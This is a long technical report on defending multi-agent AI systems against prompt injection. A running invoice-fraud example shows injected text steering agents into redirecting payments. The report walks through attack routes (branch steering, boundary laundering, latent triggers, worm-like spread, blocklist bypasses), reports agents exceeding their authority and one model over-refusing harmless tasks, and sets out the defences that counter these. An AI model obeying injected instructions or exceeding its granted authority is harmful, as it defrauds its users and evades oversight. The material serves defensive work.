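Cutting off access also takes time. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, revoking a permission during a task has to interrupt the agents, because a check at the start would miss the change. Zhan and colleagues measured the delay in a small smart-home service, where an assistant that had read a corrupted schedule was controlling a lamp. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work, when seven bad commands had already gone through. Thirteen more were on their way, the earliest due 7.6 seconds later. A control message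 to the busiest site could take up to 2.3 seconds, so the system had time to act, but not much.

#### When the cap fails

Agents that share a running total can still exceed a spending cap if the system returns money to the budget too early. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that stops waiting for a slow worker and refunds its share, after which the worker finishes anyway. With a cap of 10,000 euros, the company could lose 20,000. The paper therefore proposes a "quarantined" category in the accounts, alongside available, reserved and spent.

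*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets. Its remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program in which a parent agent spends money it has already passed to a child. This catches an easy mistake before the program runs, but any code that can create a new budget can bypass the check.

### The Bounded Agents model

*Bounded Agents*, a 2026 paper by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, provides a formal model of how authority shrinks along a delegation chain. An agent's scope, S, has four parts:

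- R is the set of resources it may use.
- A is the set of action types it may perform, such as reading or paying.
- D is the set of data classes it may handle, such as internal or confidential.
- X is the set of forbidden combinations of action types.

When an agent passes on authority, software outside the model combines the giver's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
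```

The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it gets every prohibition from either one. For example, suppose that Ana's company forbids editing bank details and approving payments in the same session:

| | Orchestrator | Payments role | Payments agent after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Mailbox, supplier records, payment system | Payment system | Payment system |
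| A | Read, edit, pay | Pay | Pay |
| D | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| X | Edit with pay | None | Edit with pay |

The chain also has a budget, which includes limits on how many times authority can be passed on and how many irreversible actions the agents can take. Each resource gets a score between 0 and 1, weighted 40% on how many people and systems it affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to undo and 20% on how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88.

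An agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources that lie within its scope and whose score fits within its remaining budget:

```
BRmax(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p) }
```

Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1 and the session has already used 0.1. The orchestrator has 0.9 left, so it could reach all four resources above if they were in its scope. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each step down the chain. A sub-agent would have 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 left, enough for the document and the calendar. An agent below that would have 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.39 left, enough only for the calendar.

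#### The theorem and its proof

Muruaga proves that the maximal blast radius never grows along a chain. The proof compares an agent with the one that delegated to it:

```
R(child) ⊆ R(parent)              scopes can only narrow
ceiling(child) ≤ ceiling(parent)  ceilings can only fall
spent(child) ≥ spent(parent)      a child inherits what its parent has spent

so  ceiling(child) − spent(child) ≤ ceiling(parent) − spent(parent)
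so  BRmax(child) ⊆ BRmax(parent)
```

The child can choose only from its parent's resources and has no more remaining budget, so its parent can reach anything it can. The same argument applies at every later step. The theorem still allows the radius to stay the same at every step, which can happen if the company gives each sub-agent the orchestrator's full scope and ceiling.

The definition also counts resources rather than money, so the payment system is a single resource whether the agent pays 980 euros or 1.2 million. The ceiling on irreversible actions is closer to the loss formula, since a ceiling of two payments would limit the loss to 20,000 euros.

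### A sub-agent that misleads its parent

Muruaga concludes that if an attacker compromises a sub-agent, the scope and budget at its position in the chain limit the damage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes the same claim about an agent that analyses documents and then tries to write to the user's mailbox. The claim is correct for the sub-agent's own requests. For example, the payment system will refuse any payment request from the mail agent, whatever the attacker has written in the invoice.

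The mail agent's report can still get the other agents to act within their own scopes, so the thief doesn't need the mail agent to make a payment. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares what each agent may do itself but doesn't establish that the mail agent's scope limits the damage.

A safer way to use the theorem is to find the highest agent in the chain that the attacker can mislead and take that agent's scope as the limit. For a compromised mail agent, that is the orchestrator, whose scope covers all three of Ana's permissions. Even this limit is too low if another agent has permissions from outside the chain, such as the records agent's standing right to merge duplicate suppliers.

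Muruaga's threat model assumes that the attacker fully compromises only one principal. It accounts for false reports by listing sub-agents' messages as untrusted. However, if an agent counts as compromised whenever an attacker steers its actions, a single invoice can compromise both the mail agent and the orchestrator. The theorem still holds with several compromised principals, as Muruaga points out, but it then limits the attacker only to the combined scopes of all of them.

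The assumption also excludes an attacker who controls agents on separate branches of the chain. The theorem limits each agent's reach to that of its parent, but it doesn't limit what the agents can do together. Assuming a single compromise is optimistic for a company that runs all its agents on the same model.

### How permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

An attacker can steal confidential documents through an agent that is allowed to read them and to email outsiders, because an ordinary permission system checks each request separately. Removing either permission would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent legitimate work.

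Muruaga's model handles this by keeping a list of the action types that agents have already used in the session. If X forbids combining "read confidential" with "send outside", the system allows whichever comes first and refuses the other. This proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. Such a sequence would have to include both actions of a forbidden pair, and the system would have refused the second because the first was already on the list.

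The proof holds only under conditions that a company could easily fail to meet. X has to contain a pair for every result the company wants to prevent. The system also has to decide on one action at a time, because two sub-agents acting at the same moment could each find the list empty. Some thefts take three steps, such as reading a document, saving a copy and sharing the copy through an internal message, so the software can also forbid sequences of more than two actions.

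In Ana's case, forbidding "edit bank details" together with "pay" would stop the thief. After the records agent changed the account number, the system would refuse the payment, even though a different agent had requested it. It would also refuse every other payment in the session, because the rule covers types of action rather than particular suppliers. The company could avoid this by editing records in one session and paying in another, but the list starts empty in each session, so the thief's change on Monday would no longer block the payment on Friday. Muruaga tested this kind of split and acknowledges that the system allowed it.

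### The evaluation

Muruaga reports 3,154 test cases, of which 949 measure how much useful work agents still get done and 2,205 test security or the delegation rules. Most of the cases come from three public benchmarks. AgentDojo has agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while an attacker interferes, and InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) are collections of attacks on agents that use tools.

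For the AgentDojo attacks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result doesn't depend on whether the attack would have led the model to make that call.

| Test set and attack | Success without the model's checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
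| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

The checks work best against theft because it usually takes two actions that a company can forbid in combination, while destruction and manipulation often take only one. On AgentDojo, the main defence against destruction and manipulation is a list of the resources and actions that the user's task needs, written before the session starts. If the task involves writing to the calendar, the attacker can write to it too. This overlap explains 14 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded. The other four succeeded because the forbidden combinations did not include reading followed by deleting.

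InjecAgent shows how much depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The 60.4% success rate for direct harm comes from single actions within the agent's scope. The thief's 9,800-euro payment would be similar if the thief were already on file as a supplier, because the action and resource would be allowed and the amount would be under the limit.

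The security measures lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions. In banking, the domain closest to Ana's, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under strict enforcement and to 58.8% with approvals. The approval figures assume that a person is always available to answer.

On an idle laptop, the checks typically took 0.05 milliseconds, and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These times exclude the network and any separate policy server, but a model call usually takes seconds, so the delay would hardly matter.

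The evidence for the theorem itself is thinner. Muruaga ran 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. The scenarios include attempts to exceed a scope or a budget, but the paper lists none where a sub-agent's false report misleads its parent. The AgentDojo tests insert the attack directly into one agent's tool calls, so they don't cover that case either. Muruaga also wrote the tests meant to simulate an attacker who knows the system, and presents no data from any company using the system.

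### The smallest cut that stops an attack

Another way to measure a system is to count the fewest links someone would have to remove to stop an attack. In Ana's company, the thief gets paid only if the records agent enters the new account number and the payments agent then pays that supplier. Removing the link from the orchestrator to the records agent would stop the theft and still let the company pay every supplier whose details haven't changed. Removing the link from the mail agent to the orchestrator would also stop the theft, but it would stop all the work. If the mail agent could also message the records agent directly, the company would have to block both routes to the records agent.

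The number of links is therefore less useful than the disruption caused by removing them. Zhan and colleagues score each possible cut by how much healthy work it would interrupt, and ignore cuts that can't take effect in time. In the smart-home test, the least disruptive cut removed the assistant's permission to control the lamp. Users continued to get answers, though some still relied on the corrupted schedule.

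Zha and Wang point out that finding the minimum set of cuts is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They add that it may be impossible to list all the dangerous routes in advance. Zhan and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by working only with the agents currently running. A fast method also exists when the available switches nest inside one another.

A cut also has to be one the company can enforce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* considers an attack in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents until a message triggers it. In theory, removing either the hidden instructions or the triggers would stop the attack, but a company can't be sure it has found them all. Backups that the agents can't touch and an authorisation check outside the model are more dependable.

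### Thresholds and distances

A company with hundreds of agents may want to know whether a compromise would die out or keep spreading. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, calculate this for two kinds of link. A technical link, such as a shared credential, lets an attacker break into the next agent. A persuasion link lets a compromised agent talk the next one into doing something with its own permissions. For each kind, they multiply the average number of links per agent by the chance that an attack crosses one, then add the two results.

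If the sum is above one, an attack can reach a large share of the agents. In their example, the technical links contribute 0.8 and the persuasion links 0.4. A security team that counted only the technical links would expect the attack to die out. Counting both gives 1.2, and a large outbreak would reach about 31% of the agents.

Dividing the network into isolated segments doesn't help if agents can still message one another across them. If the persuasion links alone contributed 1.5, a large outbreak would reach at least 58% of the agents, however many segments there were. These figures assume that agents are connected at random and that a persuaded agent can spread the attack through both kinds of link. If it can only persuade other agents, the outbreak in the example with 0.8 and 0.4 dies out.

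*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* shows how an attack that would die out in either of two groups of agents alone can persist by spreading between them. Within its own group, each infected agent infects an average of 0.75 others in the first group and 0.45 in the second. When each infected agent also infects 0.40 or 0.55 agents in the opposite group, the combined rate is 1.092 and the attack keeps spreading. Stronger isolation lowers that rate to 0.381. All these numbers are invented for illustration, so they don't measure how likely such an outbreak is.

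Parisel measures how far apart an agent's permissions are in the company's organisational structure. The distance between two resources is small if they are in the same department and quadruples with each additional level up the hierarchy at which their branches meet, with extra weight for sensitive resources. In a made-up company with ten agents, three had permissions only in finance and scored 0.055. When Parisel included the agents they could influence, some of which worked in engineering, the scores rose to 0.219. Counting influence in this way would flag an agent such as Ana's mail agent, whose own permissions look harmless. But the measure assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it, because both involve the same resource, and it leaves out time and financial loss.

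Counting what an agent can reach also leaves out how likely an attack is. Ana's four agents have the same combined reach, but strangers can send text directly only to the mail agent. Nagaraj and Lee adapt banks' formula for expected loan losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the blast radius. Suppose thieves send the company 200 malicious invoices a year, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the full cap of 50,000 euros. The expected loss is 100,000 euros a year. If better models reduce the success rate to one in a thousand, the expected loss falls to 10,000 euros a year, but a single successful invoice can still cost 50,000.

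## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

Better models make a malicious invoice less likely to succeed, but a company also needs limits that hold when one does. The usual approach is to assume that an attacker can steer the model, and to have an enforcement point, a component outside the model, make the final decision to permit or block each action. Rashidi (2026) explains in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who steers the model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that agents have also exceeded their authority with no attacker present, including in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

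The agent must not be able to change the rules that limit it. If the rules are in a settings file that the records agent can edit, a steered agent can delete the rule that blocks an action and then take that action. The company should therefore run the enforcement point under a separate account and let only people edit its rules.

### One blocked call, step by step

Suppose Ana's company adds a rule that no agent may change a supplier's bank details until someone in finance has confirmed the new number by phone. The thief's invoice arrives, and the orchestrator asks the records agent to update the account.

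1. The records agent's model returns text that names the editing tool, the supplier and the thief's account number.
2. The agent's program sends the call to the enforcement point along with its token. The program has no other route to the supplier records.
3. The enforcement point checks the agent's identity and the token's audience, expiry and scope, all of which are valid.
4. It works out what the call would change. The tool has a general name such as "update_supplier", but this call would change the bank account.
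5. It looks up the rule for that field and finds no confirmation of the new number.
6. It refuses the call, records the refusal in a log that the agent can't edit, and returns an error.
7. It blocks further actions on this invoice, because the orchestrator might otherwise try to create a new supplier entry with the same number.

A separate policy service can make the decision in step 5, so the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system all follow one set of rules. Bhushan points to AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, as a standard way for enforcement points to request such decisions from a policy service.

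Step 4 needs care because a file name could point to a harmless file when the system decides whether to allow an operation and to a different file when the operation runs. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that guards against this by identifying the exact object before deciding, then checking that the operation reaches the same object when it runs.

Rashidi reports that the Open Agent Passport, which checks calls before they run, cut attackers' success rate in tests from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming that nobody had compromised the enforcement software itself. A policy that refused everything would also reach 0%, so the result means little without a count of the legitimate tasks that still succeeded. Surapani and colleagues similarly want researchers to report wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and the delay as well as the attacks stopped.

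Lists of forbidden commands are a poor way to restrict an agent. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub by having a language model propose ways around them and running its proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. It is safer to list the few operations an agent may perform and block everything else by default.

Checking each call separately can also let through a permitted call whose supporting evidence has gone stale, as *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes. In Ana's company, a phone confirmation from March shouldn't cover a different account number in November, so the confirmation has to include the number. Rules against combinations of actions, such as editing bank details and paying in the same session, catch some other cases that separate checks miss.

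### Credential brokers

An agent that has the database password can easily bypass an enforcement point. A credential broker prevents this by holding the secret itself and performing the approved operation for the agent. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng et al., 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills that found persistent credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%.

MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is a broker between agents and services such as Gmail and Slack. It starts with no permissions. The agent submits the calls it plans to make, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers them and asks the user to approve any that are missing. It then checks each call and forwards it with the user's real credentials only if the approved permissions cover it. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the time a request took.

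MiniScope can't restrict an agent more finely than the underlying service's permissions allow. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop a steered model from making extra calls within a permission the user has already granted. If Ana has granted "approve payments", the broker will forward the call that approves the thief's 9,800-euro payment. Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope for single agents and left multi-agent systems for later work.

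SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, has the user authorise one operation instead of a type of operation. Suppose the payments agent proposes to pay 980 euros into a particular account, once, before 10:00. The broker, which Yu and colleagues call the custodian, adds a random number, and Ana's device shows her the operation. If she approves it with her passkey, the device signs this value:

```
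β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

o      the operation: type, account, amount, expiry, number of uses
r      the random number, which the custodian accepts only once
H      a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint
label  fixed text that keeps this signature from being valid elsewhere
‖      joins the parts together
```

The custodian recomputes β from the operation it is about to perform. If a compromised agent has changed 980 euros to 9,800, the result no longer matches Ana's signature and the custodian refuses. Her passkey also produces the key that unlocks the stored secret, so a thief who only copies the custodian's storage can't read the secret. A thief who controls the custodian while it is working can still read the secret from memory.

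A call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. Yu and colleagues used a software substitute for the passkey, so the figure excludes the time Ana would need to read the request and touch her security key, which would be thousands of times longer.

A steered agent can still propose the thief's payment. Ana would see 9,800 euros and an unfamiliar account number, and if she approved it, the custodian would pay, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also allow standing grants, which permit repeated use until they expire. These suit reading an inbox, but a standing grant for payments would let a steered agent make any payment the grant's terms allow. Brokers therefore block attacks that use stolen credentials but not attacks that steer the agent through messages.

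### Tracking where each value came from

The broker checks the account number in a request but can't determine whether it came from the supplier record or from a stranger's email. Data-flow control labels each value and checks the labels when the value reaches a tool.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) uses two models. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program before any outside text arrives. A second model has no tools and only extracts values from that text. An interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

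For one of Ana's invoices, the planning model might write:

```python
invoice  = read_next_invoice()
supplier = extract("supplier", invoice)
account  = extract("account number", invoice)
amount   = extract("amount due", invoice)

if account != supplier_record(supplier).account:
    update_record(supplier, account)
pay(supplier, amount)
```

The instruction hidden in the thief's invoice can't add a step to this program, because the planning model never reads it. But the program already updates the record whenever the account number differs, so an invoice with a different number would redirect the payment even without a hidden instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering, where untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing steps run.

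A policy on the labels can stop it. In the program above, `account` has the source "outside email", so the company can refuse any `update_record` call whose account number has that source and no confirmation from finance. The same rule wouldn't work for `pay`, because every invoice amount comes from an outside email and the rule would block every payment. A `pay` call needs a trusted check that makes the amount acceptable, such as a match with a purchase order. Zhou and Zhang call this endorsement.

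*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a similar system built by Microsoft researchers. Fides lets the model plan as it goes, so it has to label the conversation as well as the data. Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ana and Carla another, only Ana may read a summary of both.

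Once the model reads an untrusted email, everything in its context becomes untrusted, and the policy engine can refuse any consequential tool call. Fides avoids this by keeping the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. When the model needs something from the email, a second model without tools can extract it in a fixed format, such as a number.

With its policies enforced, Fides stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Without enforcement, some attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including Fides. When both enforced the same policies, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Those models are old, but the comparison suggests that hiding data lets an agent complete more tasks under strict policies.

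### Keeping the labels between agents

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent with CaMeL, then asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the message as a user's request and added a step to send the email.

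Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted text, some request will let that text change an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure alone. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass the result of one call into the next, which is roughly an orchestrator's job.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables:

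```python
records_agent(
    message="Compare this account number with the supplier's record.",
    variables={"account": account},
)
```

The interpreter blocks the call if the instruction depends on any tool's output. The records agent's planning model receives the instruction but not the account number. The account number keeps its label when it passes to the new agent, so a rule about outside emails still applies.

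To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each model under each setting, as well as 97 ordinary tasks with no attack. Each cell in the table gives the results with no CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% |
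| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5%, 0.0% | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4%, 0.0% | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 67.6%, 44.1%, 35.5% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. Excluding those refusals, it completed 91.1% of the harmless tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

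Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the overhead of multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 went from completing most of its tasks to completing a quarter of them. GPT-5.5 completed 64 tasks instead of 84 and gained no measurable security, because no attack had worked on it without multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model. A company would be giving up completed tasks for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, which seems worthwhile for agents that move money and less so for agents that book meeting rooms.

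Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program in advance. If an invoice refers to a corrected total in a spreadsheet, an ordinary agent opens the spreadsheet, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

The researchers ran these tests without any data-flow policies, so the 0.0% covers attacks that change an agent's plan but not false values that pass through an unchanged plan. The interpreter can also miss an indirect dependency. If a program sets a flag only when an email contains the word "urgent", the flag reveals something about the email even when the program leaves it unset, but the unset flag can keep its trusted label. The guarantee applies only to agents arranged as a tree, like Ana's, not to agents that message one another freely.

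### Separating tasks, machines and messages

Ana's records agent has a standing right to merge duplicate supplier entries, and it keeps that right while it works on her invoices. If the company runs the duplicate search under a separate agent identity and gives only that identity the merge right, an attacker who steers the invoice work can't use the right. Microsoft (2026) warns that one misconfigured permission may do more damage with an agent than with a traditional service account, because the agent can work across several systems in one task.

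Authority should also end when the task does. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that revokes each token as soon as its subtask closes. The orchestrator's token in Ana's workflow would then stop working at 9:20, when the task is done, instead of at 10:00. Separate identities and short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials, but they don't affect what one agent can persuade another to do.

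A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections that an agent's software can reach. It stops a malicious skill from reading keys elsewhere on the computer, and it closes the route through stored files if the program discards the sandbox after each session. The slowdown can be moderate. IsolateGPT, which isolates the third-party applications an agent uses from one another, added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries, according to Rashidi.

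A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing permitted channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows outgoing mail, a compromised agent can send confidential data in an ordinary-looking email. Agents can also exploit weaknesses in badly configured sandboxes. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and used weaknesses deliberately built into containers.

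A company can also restrict which agents may message each other. In Ana's workflow, the mail agent needs to message only the orchestrator. If a program outside the models enforces that restriction, using signed messages to confirm the sender, the mail agent can't ask the records agent for a change directly. But the thief's text still travels through the orchestrator, which the mail agent has to message to do its work.

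For those paths, the company can limit what a message may contain. The mail agent's program could return only a supplier number, an amount and an account number, each in a fixed format. This would keep out the thief's instructions but not the false account number. It would also exclude some useful information, such as a supplier's note that this invoice replaces last month's.

A hop limit stops a message, or the work it starts, after a set number of transfers. It would have shortened the chain in Microsoft Research's test, where one message circulated among six agents for more than 12 minutes. Software has to keep the count and attach it to whatever an agent writes in response, because otherwise the count would restart at zero whenever an agent rewrote a request in its own words. A hop limit doesn't help against the thief's invoice, which takes the same number of hops as a genuine one.

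Rate limits slow a spreading compromise but rarely end it. With the AgentWorm study's figures for its most resistant model, where each contact has a 40% chance of infection and owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, fewer contacts slow the early growth like this:

| Contacts per cycle | Growth per cycle | Cycles until about 1,000 agents are infected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 + 2.0 − 0.05 = 2.95 | 6 to 7 |
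| 1 | 1 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 1.35 | 23 to 24 |

The infection would die out only if the limit were below one contact every eight cycles, which would make most agents useless. The slower growth still gives a company more than three times as long to notice it. A limit on payments per minute also gives the company time, and reduces how much it can lose before anyone responds.

### Choosing a plan that needs less authority

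There are two ways to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. A company can remove unneeded permissions from a plan the agent has already chosen, or have the agent choose a plan that needs fewer.

MiniScope uses mathematical optimisation to find the smallest set of permissions that covers an agent's planned calls. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to make the same choice, commercial models scored 70 to 83% and open models 20 to 34%. They also used MiniScope's method to find six real connectors that held more permissions than they needed.

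But the smallest set for a bad plan can still be large. If Ana's orchestrator plans to update supplier records whenever an account number changes, no calculation can remove the permission to edit them. Zhou and Zhang express their preference for a plan within existing permissions as a condition:

```
choose a plan π from Π  such that  A(π) ⊆ G

Π     plans that would achieve the goal well enough
A(π)  the permissions that plan π requires
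G     the permissions already granted
```

For Ana, G could cover reading the mailbox, reading supplier records and approving payments. A plan that pays only the invoices with matching account numbers would then satisfy the condition, but a plan that updates records would not.

Models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that a task needs. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models picked a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. They propose showing the planning model how much privilege each option uses, so it can consider this before acting. A model steered by an attacker could ignore that information, so the enforcement point still has to limit the agent to G.

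*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two permissions can each be sufficient and minimal for a task without either containing the other. For example, an agent could verify a new bank account by reading confidential contracts or by sending the account number to an outside checking service. A person has to decide whether the company objects more to the internal access or to the outside disclosure.

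An agent also may not know what access it needs until it has looked. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting it limited access to explore, then having it ask for the rest. Ana's agents could read the week's invoices with read-only tokens, then request authority to pay a specific list. That request is much more precise than "approve payments", but the agent draws up the list after reading the thief's invoice, whereas CaMeL fixes the program before the agent reads any invoices. The purchase-order check therefore matters more.

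### Human approval

Companies often have a person decide the cases that rules can't settle. Zhu and colleagues describe four patterns in current products: asking for approval before every call, asking only before risky ones, asking once when the user connects a service, and never asking. They argue that asking before every call often leads to decision fatigue, in which people stop weighing each request. Costa and colleagues note that attackers can also use social engineering on the person who approves. NIST's decision to stop accepting tap-to-approve login prompts is practical evidence of this fatigue.

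Habit probably does as much harm as annoyance. Suppose Ana receives 40 approval requests a week and one in 400 is malicious. She would see a malicious request about every ten weeks, after approving about 400 legitimate ones, and it would look much like the rest.

There is little evidence on how people respond to approval requests in agent systems. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent programs, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found that the system asked for confirmation at rates between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. They assumed that the user would decide correctly. Yu and colleagues leave the burden of approvals to future work. Neither study measured the share of harmful requests that people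 refuse, the figure a company would most need before relying on approval.

Supporters of human approval reply that people do better with a few specific requests. Zhou and Zhang would reuse an approval while its conditions still hold, group related operations into one request, and ask again only when the agent needs more authority or the user's intention is unclear. SUDP supports this by letting one signature cover a list of exact operations. Ana could get a single request on Friday, showing the old and new account numbers for the two invoices where they changed. The authorisation server should send it to her phone, as in the approval protocol CIBA, instead of relying on a button in the agent's window.

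This seems right to the extent that Ana can check something. She has a reason to phone the supplier if the request shows both account numbers, but not if it only reads "approve payment run?" The advice is based more on reasoning about attention than on measurements, though. *Trust Is Not a Score* also notes that a policy can depend on more reviewing than people have time for, so the company should decide what happens to requests that nobody answers. Refusing them is safer, even if some suppliers get paid late.

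### The controls compared

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Calls outside the rules, however the attacker steered the model | Harmful calls that the rules permit, and routes that avoid the check | Writing and updating rules, and some refused legitimate work |
| Credential broker | Theft and reuse of secrets | Harmful operations within a permission, or ones that the user approves | 1–6% more time with MiniScope; 0.76 milliseconds a call with SUDP, plus the user's time |
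| Data-flow control | Hidden instructions that change an agent's plan and, with suitable policies, values from untrusted sources | False values that no policy covers | With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of tasks instead of 86.6% |
| One identity per task | Use of permissions that belong to other work | Misuse of the task's own permissions | More identities to issue and track |
| Sandbox | Lasting changes to files, and theft of other secrets on the computer | Messages and permitted network channels | Under 30% more time on most queries with IsolateGPT |
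| Allowed message paths and formats | Contact between agents that don't need it, and free-text instructions | False values in a permitted format | Useful notes that don't fit the format |
| Hop and rate limits | Long relays and rapid losses | Short attacks such as the thief's invoice | Delays to legitimate work |
| Plan that needs less authority | Misuse of permissions that the task can do without | Misuse of the permissions that remain | More cases for people to handle |
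| Human approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer notices | Requests that look normal, and approvals given out of habit | Attention and waiting time |

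## Tracing, revoking and recovering after a compromise

Suppose Ana's company exchanges tokens at every hop and keeps good logs, but doesn't yet require a phone call before changing a supplier's bank details. On Monday 30 November, the thief's invoice gets through.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ana asks the orchestrator to pay the week's invoices |
| 09:03 | The records agent enters the thief's account number and saves a note that the supplier has changed banks |
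| 09:05 | The payments agent approves 9,800 euros |
| 09:12 | Ana sees the payment, knows that this supplier usually charges about 1,000 euros, and calls the security team |
| 09:14 | The team stops the orchestrator |
| 09:15 | The payments agent, still running, sends a genuine payment of 6,000 euros to another supplier and gets no reply |
| 09:18 | The team revokes the agents' access |
| 10:00 | The orchestrator's token from Ana's login would have expired |
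| Afternoon | The team looks for everything the invoice changed, repairs it and restarts the agents |

### What an audit record must hold

The team starts with a payment of 9,800 euros and has to find out which agent made it, for whom and why. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum that every audit event must record. For this payment, the entries would be:

| Required field | Entry |
|---|---|
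| The agent's authenticated identity | Payments agent |
| The person or system it acts for | Ana |
| The tool or resource | Payment system |
| The action and the decision | Approve 9,800 euros; allowed |
| The time, and an identifier shared by related events | 09:05, ana-week-49 |
| Any check or risk level that influenced the decision | The agent's software passed its last check |
| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None before 09:18 |

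The log must also be tamper-evident, so that nobody can change an entry without leaving a sign.

These fields describe single events, and an investigator also needs the links between them. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to record those links in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual IETF draft. They define four types of record. Interaction records contain requests, replies and approvals. Action records describe calls at the service where they took effect, and delegation records describe authority that one party gave another. Authorisation transition records cover changes in permission, such as an approval or a revocation. Each record has the same trace identifier as the rest of the task and a reference to an earlier event:

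```
trace: ana-week-49

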